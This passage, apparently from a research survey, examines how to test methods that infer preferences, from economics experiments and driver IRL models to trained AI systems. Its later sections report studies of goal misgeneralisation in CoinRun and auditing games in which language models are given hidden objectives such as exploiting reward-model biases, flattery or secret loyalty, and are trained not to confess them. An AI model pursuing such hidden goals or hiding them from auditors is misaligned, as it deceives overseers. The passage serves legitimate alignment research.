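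The agent with the blind spot shows why the complete table isn't enough. A perfect model of this agent predicts every red option the agent misses, and a machine that copies the model will miss them too, so it gets red three times in four. To do better, the machine has to treat the misses as mistakes. But the table fits just as well if the agent doesn't care about red on the far right. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help them choose between these two accounts, because both already predict perfectly. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He doubts that writing such a model would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

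Christiano also thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what a person wants wasn't well defined than to answer it. No test with a known utility can examine that possibility, because the tester has specified what the agent wants. Armstrong's robot has conflicting preferences, so it is closer to the case Christiano has in mind. But those conflicts also mean that it has no true utility function, so Armstrong could judge the result only by common sense.

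Christiano's doubts about errors would be somewhat weaker if a method could take a faulty agent's complete policy, with no description of the fault, and give advice that scores higher on the agent's true utility than copying the agent would. The method would have to work for many faults, chosen by people who hadn't seen it. Shah and colleagues made partial progress by learning unknown faults and rewards together, but they had to assume that the agent was close to optimal, and they tested the method only on small grids. Christiano could still reasonably ask for evidence that such a method works for a real person, such as someone running a shop.

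## Tests on people: assigned goals, randomised changes and held-out choices

Researchers can replace the simulated agent with a person and keep some of the toy setting's control, although nobody can give Christiano's shopkeeper a known utility function for running her shop. The table lists three ways to run such tests, starting with the one that gives the most control.

| Design | What the tester knows | What the test checks |
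|---|---|---|
| Assigned goals: pay people by a known score, then infer the score from their play | The payment rule | The inferred utility function, as far as people care only about the payment |
| Randomised changes: fit preferences on one group, then predict how another group responds to something new | The average effect of the change | The forecast in new circumstances, which can rule out some wrong utility functions |
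| Held-out choices: fit preferences on some recorded choices, then predict the others | What people chose | Only the forecast, in familiar circumstances |

### Paying people to want something

The economist Vernon Smith set out induced value, the theory behind assigned goals, in *Experimental economics* (1976). It starts from a condition called *nonsatiation*: if two options differ only in how much money they pay, and choosing costs nothing, people take the one that pays more.

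Suppose an experimenter will buy back a volunteer's first token for £5, her second for £3 and her third for £1, and tokens cost £2 each. She gains £3 on the first and £1 on the second, and would lose £1 on the third, so she should buy two, whether she is rich or poor. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) explains that her utility from buying q tokens at price p is U(R(q) − p·q), where R(q) is what the experimenter pays her for them. As long as U rises with money, the q that gives her the most money also gives her the most utility. The experimenter can therefore control what she wants without knowing how much she cares about money.

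Smith later added more conditions. *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (Harrison, 1994) describes two of them in detail. *Saliency* requires the payment to depend on what the person does, so a flat fee for turning up doesn't count. *Dominance* requires the difference in pay between options to outweigh any personal burdens or pleasures of the task. Smith also advises telling people only their own payments, because otherwise envy or generosity may affect their choices.

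Dominance is the hardest condition to check. Smith admits that the payment sets only the gross value of an action. The net value is unknown because nobody can observe how tiresome the volunteer finds thinking, calculating and pressing buttons.

The volunteer in the simulated commute earns 10 pence for every minute saved and loses 50 pence for every change, so her c, the number of minutes she would give up to avoid a change, should be 5. If she also finds each change tedious, and would pay 20 pence to avoid the tedium, she will act as if c were 7. Raising all the payments tenfold makes a minute worth £1, so the same tedium adds only 0.2 minutes and c falls to 5.2. A tester should therefore run the experiment at several levels of pay. If the estimate of c moves towards 5 as the pay rises, private motives probably caused the error. If it stays at 7, the tester should look for another cause,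 such as a fault in the behavioural model.

One such cause is risk aversion. Smith's argument about tokens covers sure amounts of money, but the commuter's route with a change is a gamble, because she might miss the connection. A cautious volunteer may avoid it even though she doesn't mind changing trains, and the observer may mistake her caution for a dislike of changes. Some experimenters deal with this by paying in lottery tickets for a single prize. If p is the chance of winning, expected utility is U(lose) + p·(U(win) − U(lose)). This is linear in p, so each extra ticket is worth the same to her and she has no reason to be cautious with them. The method relies on people following expected utility theory, though, and Harrison notes a debate about whether it works in auctions.

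Even a well-paid test relies on assumptions outside the theory, such as adequate payoffs, suitable participants and clear instructions (Smith 2002, *Method in Experiment*). If the observer infers a c of 7, the theory may be wrong, or the volunteer may have misread the screen. Asking her to work out her pay for a few example journeys beforehand would help rule out a misreading.

### Harrison's objection

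Economists argued for years about dominance in the *first-price auction*, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each person a private value for the item, and the winner receives that value minus her bid. People in these experiments tend to bid more than they would if they maximised their expected earnings.

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that researchers should judge such bids by the expected earnings people give up, not by how far the bids are from the prediction. By that standard, he found the evidence too weak to reject the simple theory.

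An example illustrates his worry. Suppose four bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and one bidder's three rivals each bid three quarters of their value. If her value is $8, her best bid is $6, which earns her $1.02 on average. If she bids $6.50, she wins more often but makes less when she wins, and earns 98 cents on average. Bidding 50 cents too much therefore costs her only about 5 cents, and a slight thrill at winning could be worth more than that to her.

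However, a mistake that costs a bidder little can still cause a large error in the inferred value. An observer who assumes that she maximises her expected earnings will multiply her bid by 4/3 and estimate her value at $8.67, which is off by 67 cents, although the mistake cost her 5 cents.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) objected to Harrison's use of median losses. The median bid rarely wins, so changing it makes little difference to expected earnings, and a median also hides the large losses. In one series of experiments, bidders earned an average of $22.48 but would have earned $48.42 by following the simple theory.

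Members of the group had also tested this directly in earlier experiments, by tripling the payoffs and later raising them as much as twentyfold. People still bid too much, and if anything bid slightly more. In the example above, a twentyfold increase would raise the cost of the mistake from 5 cents to almost a dollar.

Cox and colleagues think risk aversion can explain these bids. If a bidder's utility for winning x dollars is x^r, with r below 1, she gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. With N bidders, she bids (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r) of what the item is worth to her. With four bidders and an r of 0.5, she bids $6.86 for an item worth $8 to her. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by 20 multiplies all her utilities by the same number. For the same reason, raising the volunteer commuter's pay may not remove an error caused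 by risk aversion.

Cox and colleagues have the better evidence on auctions, because they changed the payoffs and the overbidding persisted. They also point out that someone who cared only about money would choose the best bid however little she stood to lose. If the size of the possible loss changes how people bid, they must care about something besides money. This matters for any test with an assigned goal, because if Harrison is right about an experiment, its payments didn't fully determine what people wanted.

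In a 1994 paper, Harrison tested the Allais paradox. People chose between $5 for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $5, a 10% chance of $20 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also chose between an 11% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of $20. Choosing the certain $5 and then the 10% chance of $20 violates expected utility theory. Of 20 people choosing for imaginary money, 7 chose this pair. With real money, 3 of another 20 did, and with lottery tickets, 1 of 20. Harrison calls the effect of real payment very powerful, but the difference between 7 and 3 could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 7 and 1 is better evidence.

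He also reports results from Conlisk that suggest a different explanation. About half of 236 students violated the theory when they imagined prizes of millions of dollars, compared with only 3 of 53 who played for real prizes of up to $25. But the violations also almost disappeared in a practice round with small imaginary prizes, so the students may have reacted to the size of the prizes rather than the lack of real payment. To find out whether a human fault is genuine, a tester should vary the size of the prizes separately from whether they are real.

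### Inferring what the experimenter already knows

Economists who study real auctions often infer what the item was worth to each bidder from the bids, but they can't look up the true values. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, therefore tried the same methods on bids from a laboratory auction, where the experimenters had assigned the values. If bidders maximise their expected earnings, a bidder who bids b has the value

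v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1)·g(b)),

where G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is the density of bids around b. In the example with four bidders, the second term is b/3, so the formula gives the same 4/3 as before.

Bajari and Hortacsu compared four behavioural models. Bidders maximise expected earnings in the first, are risk-averse in the second, learn from past auctions in the third, and choose better bids more often than worse ones in the fourth, much as in the Boltzmann model. The first model gave estimates quite close to the true distribution of values, but only after Bajari and Hortacsu allowed the bidders to differ from one another. They discovered this change by accident and had no clear reason to expect such differences, since the experimenters had treated all bidders alike.

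This is the tuning problem again. Bajari and Hortacsu had the true values and could see that the change helped, so the good result on those auctions is weak evidence that it would help elsewhere. In the study published in 2005, they instead reported that the risk-averse model gave reasonable estimates.

Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, applied the idea to voting. They used an earlier experiment in which people belonged to one of two parties and received 1 unit if their party won, 0.5 for a tie and nothing for a loss. Voting had a private cost, which the experimenters drew uniformly between zero and an upper limit. Merlo and Palfrey knew the limit but estimated it from the votes as if they didn't.

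Suppose a vote has a 40% chance of being decisive. A decisive vote turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, which gains 0.5, so voting is worth 0.2 on average. If half the people vote, the observer can infer that half of the costs are below 0.2 and that the upper limit on costs is 0.4. But if the observer wrongly believes that people also get 0.1 units of pleasure from voting, the observer will infer that half of the costs are below 0.3 and that the limit is 0.6.

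Merlo and Palfrey tried four accounts of why people vote, adding random variation to each. People may vote to affect the result, to help others in their party as well, because they enjoy voting, or because they follow the rule that would be best for their party if every member followed it. Estimates of the limit on voting costs were reasonably accurate under the first two accounts, much too high under the last, ethical account, and in between under the account based on enjoyment. The ethical account presumably goes wrong because it predicts that people will vote more readily, so the estimated costs must be higher to explain why they stay at home.

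The errors would matter to a government that wanted to use cash vouchers for voters to raise turnout by 10 percentage points. In the simple example above, ignoring any change in the chance of a decisive vote, the voucher must be worth a tenth of the upper limit. Because of the errors, the government would pay 0.06 units per voter when 0.04 would be enough.

Merlo and Palfrey also describe studies of real referendums on alcohol sales in Texas, where the ethical account reproduced most features of the data. The account in which people vote to affect the result predicted closer results than occurred. Yet the ethical account did worst at recovering a known cost in the laboratory. Both findings could be right, because real voters may think more about their duty than laboratory volunteers do. But the good fit in Texas doesn't show that the ethical account would correctly infer Texas voters' costs.

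This design tests the inferred utility function, or at least one number in it. Its main weakness is that the observer already knows so much else. Merlo and Palfrey built into their models the value of a win and an even spread of costs starting at zero. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test on real players, only the position of the landing pad was unknown to the observer.

### Inferring beliefs and private costs

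Once the tester has fixed the goal, an observer can use the same choices to infer other things about the person, such as what she believes. Suppose the volunteer in the simulated commute really wants only the money, so c is 5, and her β is 0.5. If she believed that the connection fails one morning in five, she would take the direct train on about 82% of mornings. If she takes it on 99%, the observer can infer that she thinks the connection fails about half the time. If c were unknown, the observer could not tell whether she believed this or disliked changing trains.

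*Inverse rational control* is a method for inferring the beliefs, private costs and rewards that best explain an animal's actions. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) suggest that when an animal seems to act suboptimally, as animals often do, it may be acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world.

Kwon and colleagues used a test task that resembles catching a firefly in the dark. A target flashes briefly, and the agent has to steer to where it was, using only noisy information about its own movement. They first trained a neural network to act well under a range of possible beliefs and costs. They then looked for the beliefs and costs under which the network was most likely to produce the recorded path. In tests on simulated agents, this method recovered the true beliefs and costs.

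That is parameter recovery, so it tests the best case, in which the agent acts rationally on its beliefs. With an animal, the experimenter knows the reward and the physics of the task but not what the animal believes. A partial check would be to change something the experimenter controls, such as how fast the joystick moves the animal. After enough practice, the inferred belief about speed should change by about the same amount, while the inferred cost of effort should stay roughly the same. If the inferred cost changes instead, the method is probably failing to separate the two.

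### Predicting the effect of a new policy

Paying people to pursue an assigned goal makes the goal known but artificial. Researchers can instead study the goals people already have by randomly changing their circumstances and checking whether the inferred preferences predict how they respond.

In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Todd and Wolpin predicted the effects of PROGRESA, a Mexican government programme that paid families whose children attended school. The government had chosen at random which villages would get the programme first. Todd and Wolpin based their predictions on a model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether to send their children to school. They fitted the model without any data from families who were already receiving the subsidy.

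The model could predict the response to a payment that was not in its data because children who go to school give up wages. Suppose a child could earn 100 pesos a week (the figures are invented), and the government offers 30 pesos a week for attending school. School then costs the family 70 pesos a week, as it would if the wage were 70. If 60% of similar children attend where the wage is 100, and 70% attend where it is 70, the subsidy should raise attendance by about 10 percentage points.

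Todd and Wolpin's predicted effects were similar to those measured in the experiment. They also used the model to look for a better policy, and found that paying more for the higher grades and nothing for the lower ones would keep children in school longer at a similar cost.

Because the government chose at random which villages got the subsidy, the difference in attendance between the two groups of villages is a good measure of the subsidy's average effect. If it had chosen the villages where parents were keenest on education, attendance might have risen more there even without the subsidy. Nobody knew the parents' true utility functions, so the test checks the forecast of their behaviour, not the values inferred for them.

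It is still a harder test than predicting more choices under the same conditions, because some wrong utility functions will fail it. One earlier account of the commuter who took the direct train on 80 mornings out of 100 gave her a c of 4.8 and a β of 0.5, and the other gave her a c of 15.9 and a β of 0.1. Suppose the railway picks half its lines at random, including hers, and on those lines cuts 3 minutes from the route that requires changing trains. The first account predicts that she will now take the direct train on 47% of mornings, and the second predicts 75%.

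A change in travel time won't expose every error, though. Another commuter had a c of 0 but believed that the connection failed every other morning, and the observer mistook her for someone with accurate beliefs and a c of 6. If the route with a change becomes 3 minutes faster, both accounts predict that she will go direct on 59% of mornings. To tell the two apart, the railway could tell a random half of its passengers how often the connection really fails. If she is told and believes it, she will go direct on about 33% of mornings, whereas someone with accurate beliefs and a c of 6 would still go direct on 80%.

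A tester who can afford only one randomised change should therefore choose one for which the rival accounts predict different responses. The subsidy in Mexico tested how parents weigh money against schooling. If parents who reluctantly send their children to work respond to money in the same way as parents who think work is good for children, the subsidy couldn't distinguish between them.

Smith's precept of *parallelism* is that what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it under similar conditions, but he adds that only further tests can show how robust a result is. Predictions about policies also need further tests. A model that correctly predicts the response to a school subsidy in Mexican villages may still be wrong about a subsidy in a city, or one twice as large.

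### Choices that the method hasn't seen

Most records of behaviour don't come from experiments. A researcher can still hold out some of the choices, fit a utility function to the rest and test how well it predicts the held-out ones.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran an unusually large test of this kind. They used IRL to infer a reward for each stretch of road from the routes people took, then measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveller chose. The match rate was 16% to 24% higher than with Google's existing method, depending on the type of vehicle. These are relative gains, so a match rate of 50% would rise to between 58% and 62%.

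This is good evidence that IRL can work on a real task with hundreds of millions of road segments, which the toy tests couldn't show, but it is weak evidence about what drivers want. The largest version had about 360 million parameters, many of them specific to a single stretch of road. It can therefore assign a street a low reward whether drivers avoid it because it is dangerous or because they wrongly think it is always jammed. If some drivers were following the app, their routes also reflect what Google had recommended.

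This isn't a problem for Google as long as people like the routes. It would matter to someone who wanted to tell drivers about a better route they had overlooked. That person would need to know whether a street has a low reward because it is dangerous or because drivers believe something false about it, since only the first is a good reason to avoid the street.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), at Delft University of Technology, tested an IRL model of drivers on real traffic and got a much worse result. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, they rebuilt a model that other researchers had designed to help self-driving cars predict what nearby drivers will do. They applied it to drone recordings of German motorways, and picked out 5,581 times a driver moved one lane to the left.

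The model assumes that drivers care about keeping up their speed, staying near the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. For every lane change, IRL estimated how much weight the driver gave to each of these aims. A simulated driver with those weights then started from the same position in the same traffic.

The choices weren't held out, because the simulated driver faced the same situation from which the method had inferred its weights. It was also given every other car's future movements. Even with these advantages, it changed lanes in only 40.2% of cases. It hit another car in 26.7%, stayed in its lane in 18.1% and left the road in 15.0%. These figures leave out the 41% of lane changes for which the method couldn't find weights. If we count those as failures, the method reproduced fewer than a quarter of the lane changes.

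When the simulated driver did change lanes, it usually cut in too late. Real drivers' average closing rate would have brought them to the car in front in about 5 seconds if neither car had changed speed, compared with about 2 seconds for the simulated driver.

Siebinga and colleagues looked at individual cases to find out why. The model assumes that drivers dislike entering a fixed area around each car. Real drivers often enter this area when they move into a gap in the next lane, and the model can only account for this by inferring that they don't much mind being close to other cars. The simulated driver therefore gives little weight to avoiding a collision. Its inferred values give it no reason to move to the crowded lane, so it stays where it is and hits the slower car in front.

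In this rare case, a test of behaviour also exposes an error about values. Nobody has the drivers' true utility functions, but they would clearly rather not crash, so a model that infers otherwise is wrong. The result also shows how IRL can make a poor model worse. Someone who chose the weights by hand would probably have given more weight to avoiding collisions, and the simulated driver might then have changed lanes at the wrong moment without hitting anything.

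The test doesn't show that IRL fails for drivers in general, because the simulated driver planned only a fifth of a second ahead. Pulling out early to pass a distant lorry brings no benefit in that time. Siebinga and colleagues left longer planning for future work and suggested replacing the fixed area with a measure of how soon two cars would collide. The test also used only cases in which the driver changed lanes, so a model that always changed lanes would have scored 100%. A fair test of an improved model should include drivers who stayed in their lane.

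Siebinga and colleagues warn against scoring a driver model only by its average distance from the real path. A simulated car that hits the one beside it may be only a metre or so from the real car's position, so the average would hide the crash. They first check whether the model produces the right manoeuvre, and only then how closely it matches the way the real driver carried it out. Testers can do the same with other kinds of behaviour by listing beforehand a few outcomes that the people in the record would obviously want to avoid, and counting how often the inferred utility function leads to them.

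## Trained AI systems as test subjects

A researcher can copy a trained neural network, reset it and run it in any environment she can build, without boredom or memory of earlier runs affecting its behaviour. This lets her come very close to repeating the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, such as the position of a lorry in motorway traffic, which she couldn't do with a human driver. She also has a record of the reward function used to train the network. Because the network's habits come from training, it may have faults that nobody would have thought to write into a toy agent.

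Two systems can get the same score for different reasons, and changing their environment can help tell them apart. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe a study by Raffin and colleagues of simulated walking robots. A simple oscillator, which moves the legs to a fixed rhythm and ignores the sensors, did about as well as trained policies on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors were noisy, the trained policies got much worse, but the oscillator kept walking.

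The reward function used to train a network is an imperfect guide to its values, because the network may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with reward during training.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still tended to run to the end of the level, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to look for coins. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent is as skilful in a new environment as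 before but pursues the wrong goal. If the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, they count that as a failure of capability instead.

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. In the test levels, a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. The trained agent's 59% success rate is therefore weak evidence that it values coins. An agent can pick up most of those coins by accident, and the small lead may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. The 2021 experiments used a different one and gave quite different scores.

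More varied training largely fixes the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Di Langosco and colleagues saw the same trend when they placed the coin randomly in a growing share of the training levels.

The original agent can mislead someone testing value inference. A method that watches it in the altered levels and infers that its goal is to reach the right-hand end is probably correct, but a tester who compares that answer with the training reward will mark it wrong. She will pass a method that watches only the training levels and infers that the goal is to collect coins. Both reward functions have zero regret in the training levels, so only changed environments can separate them. Before scoring any method against the training reward, a tester should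 therefore treat that reward as a guess about the network's goal and try to refute it by moving objects around, though she can only test the changes she thinks of.

### Planting a goal for auditors to find

A researcher can also deliberately put a goal into a model and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues introduced such an exercise in 2025. Their language model's hidden objective was to exploit the biases of the reward models that score its answers.

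*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant as having it. At first the models often revealed their behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them further not to.

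An investigator, also a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another model to write varied opening texts, which the tested model continues as plain text, outside the chat format.

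The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool's advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned it from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody planted the goals that matter in a real model, and they may be harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

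The known utility here is the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios, and every one displayed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This is good evidence that the behaviour is present, but weaker evidence about the model's values. A habit of flattering people doesn't show how much accuracy the model would give up to flatter someone, and the investigator doesn't have to find that out. The model also keeps whatever goals it picked up in earlier training, so the tester knows at most one term of its utility function.

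These tests need a control model with nothing planted, just as the test with coloured options needed an agent choosing at random. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports asking an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related training. It falsely confessed on four, including by affirming that it had a hidden objective. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted behaviour will still invent a goal under a certain system prompt, but the goal is typically generic and changes between answers. A model with a planted behaviour tends to name the same specific behaviour each time. Consistency across fresh conversations is therefore better evidence than any single confession.

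Auditors can also examine a model's internal activations. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three objectives in models from two families. The objectives were to promote an imaginary brand of mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to work the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. The method breaks a model's activations down into recurring patterns and ranks them. The pattern for the planted objective came first in all six runs. But the ranking depended on comparing conversations that showed the objective with others that didn't, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't start with conversations sorted that way.

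### Goals that come from the prompt

Researchers can instead give a language model a goal in its instructions, which takes much less work. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the model didn't need to explore or remember anything.

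All of the agent's moves were optimal in grids without inner walls, compared with 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. One would expect these results from an agent that is trying to reach the square but isn't very good at mazes, which suggests that the prompt is a fairly reliable guide to the agent's utility.

The prompt given to a model is not a complete record of its goals. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A method that inferred a slight preference for keys would describe the model's behaviour correctly,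 but a tester who compared the result only with the prompt would count it as an error.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs. The commuter who underrates the connection was hard to interpret because nobody could see what she believed, but a researcher can at least search a network's activations. They trained a small classifier to work out from the activations what the model took each square to be. It was correct for roughly 70% of squares, and even in the largest grids its best guess at the goal's position was less than two squares off on average. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map decoded from its activations were true.

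That figure needs a comparison with shuffled maps. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards any given square, so many wrong moves would also count as optimal on a map with the goal in a random place. Over all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. The share for the decoded map rose above that for the real grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but with more candidates, more moves will count as optimal whatever the model represents. In a preliminary experiment, changing activations at a single layer had no effect on the model's behaviour. The decoded maps may well reflect something the model uses, but the evidence so far is mostly correlational.

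Instructions can also set a balance between goals. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models scenes in which someone asks how her cake tasted. The prompt states the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted a behavioural model from psychology, in which a speaker makes Boltzmann choices and weighs being informative, being kind, and how the balance between the two will look to the listener.

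Telling the models to be informative or kind moved the fitted weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions do for people. The correct answer is only partly known, because the instruction determines the direction of the change, but nobody knows what weight on kindness "make someone feel good" should produce. A method whose weights were all too high by the same amount would still pass, much as three badly wrong estimates of c correlated perfectly with the true values.

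### Scoring a utility function by how well it predicts

*Maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, puts a number on MacDermott and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, they consider every level of success that an agent could have by a utility function U, and find the most random policy that reaches each level. In a Markov decision process, these are the maximum causal entropy policies, one for each value of β. The score of a policy π is

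MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, E is the average over what π does, π_β(a | s) is the probability that the prediction gives to the action taken, and n is the number of actions available. MEG is therefore the advantage of the best prediction from U over random guessing.

Suppose the mouse in their example goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. Kosoy's competence score g would be zero for the mouse that runs away, because every policy does at least as well. A tester who uses MEG to infer values must therefore check the sign of β.

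MacDermott and colleagues infer an unknown utility function by searching for the one with the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent the candidates. They tested this in a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1, and wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They calculated the agents' policies directly from the reward, without training, so the utility is known as reliably as in any toy test. Their tables give two reasons for caution about value inference.

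The first concerns goals that are easy to satisfy. As the goal region grew from one square to four, the optimal agent's MEG for its true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since more policies do well when the target is large. But the best function the search found still scored 35.4. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than its true reward does. An observer would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't care about the other goal squares. Counting policies encourages the same mistake, because fewer random policies hit a smaller target. Blocking the nearest squares would reveal the mistake, because the agent would then head for the others.

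The other warning is that random slips can lead an observer who picks the highest-scoring reward function away from the true one. When an agent made a random move a tenth of the time, its true reward scored only 2.4, while the best function found scored 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this gap, but misspecification probably explains it. The agent slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a maximum-entropy policy with the true reward hardly ever makes such a bad mistake unless β is so low that it predicts badly everywhere. A function that penalises the cliff less avoids this problem.

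MacDermott and colleagues list other limits of MEG. Calculating it requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough. The score applies only to the situations the agent meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. If the tester allows utility functions that score the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. This is the exact-table problem again, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.

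### When the trained network is the observer

In other recent work, the agents are simulated and the network makes the inferences. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 places. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five of the places are closed. She chooses a place she believes is open and takes roughly the shortest route. The network sees the first part of her path and some of her earlier trips, then predicts her destination. The table shows how often its first guess was right when the pedestrians had combinations of beliefs absent from the training data. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

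| Observer | 25% of path seen | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from past visits only | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Network that sees only the current path | 13% | 26% | 40% | 43% |
| Network that first infers preferences and beliefs | 19% | 34% | 48% | 52% |
| Bayesian method with a good model of how pedestrians walk | 25% | 34% | 48% | 94% |

The network that infers preferences and beliefs performs about as well as the Bayesian method through the middle of the walk. It does much worse at the end, even though the pedestrian has arrived, because it averages over all her steps, so the last one has little effect.

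The simulator supplies the true preferences and beliefs, so there is no better standard for checking the network's answers. But the network was trained on the true answers for 15 pedestrians. The experiment shows that what it learned carries over to new pedestrians. Doering and colleagues don't claim that preferences can be worked out from behaviour alone, and with real people there would be no labels to train on.

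The inferred beliefs were also poor. The network got 76.1% of the open-or-closed entries right, but no pedestrian thinks that more than five places are closed, so always answering "open" would get at least 79% right. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the 76.1% figure is not very informative and prefer a score that concentrates on the closed places. The network got 33.3% on that score, while always answering "open" would get zero. When they removed the part that infers beliefs, the network forecast destinations about as well as before, so accurate forecasts are no evidence that it has the beliefs right.

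In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent each value, such as safety, by its own reward function, and each agent by the weights it gives to these values. Their method learns the reward functions and the weights, using IRL on demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of paths. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

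They point out that the weights are hard to learn on the roads because the values are correlated. If every faster road were also safer, someone who cared only about speed would drive exactly like someone who cared only about safety. Asking a driver which of two paths she prefers can help, because the choice can be between a fast, dangerous road and a slow, safe one even if she never faces that choice on her way to work. In a simulation, the tester can compare the inferred weights with the real ones, but she can't test the list of values, which the method takes as given. If a real driver also cared about avoiding tolls, the method would have to account for this by changing the weight on something else.

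### Values with no answer to compare them with

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the values of AI agents whose utility is unknown. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments, and each task puts two values in conflict. Each task has two reference solutions, one for each value, and a marking scheme based on them. A language model marks what the agent did. Psychologists checked the tasks and the marking schemes.

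The 14 models tested looked very similar. On one list of moral values, each model's average score was between 5.94 and 6.27, and either care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14. On a list of everyday values, privacy was in the bottom two for every model. The scores changed with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

The models' similar scores have several possible explanations. The models may have similar values, since they learned from much the same text. But the tasks may also make loyalty easy to act on and privacy easy to overlook, or the marker may notice one more readily than the other. The psychologists can confirm that a marking scheme is sensible, but they can't confirm that an agent which shared a file did so because it cares little about privacy. The agent may not have noticed that the file was private.

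Dong and colleagues also gave agents written skills designed to steer them towards particular values, and their scores changed decisively. This shows that the benchmark responds to a change in instructions, as in the study of polite replies, but it doesn't show that a model's score without such instructions is right. A stronger check would be to compare the scores of models with planted values, such as those in AuditBench, with those of the same models before planting. If training a model to put animal welfare first didn't raise its score on a task that pits animal welfare against profit, the task or the marking would be faulty.

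### Counting policies for a small trained network

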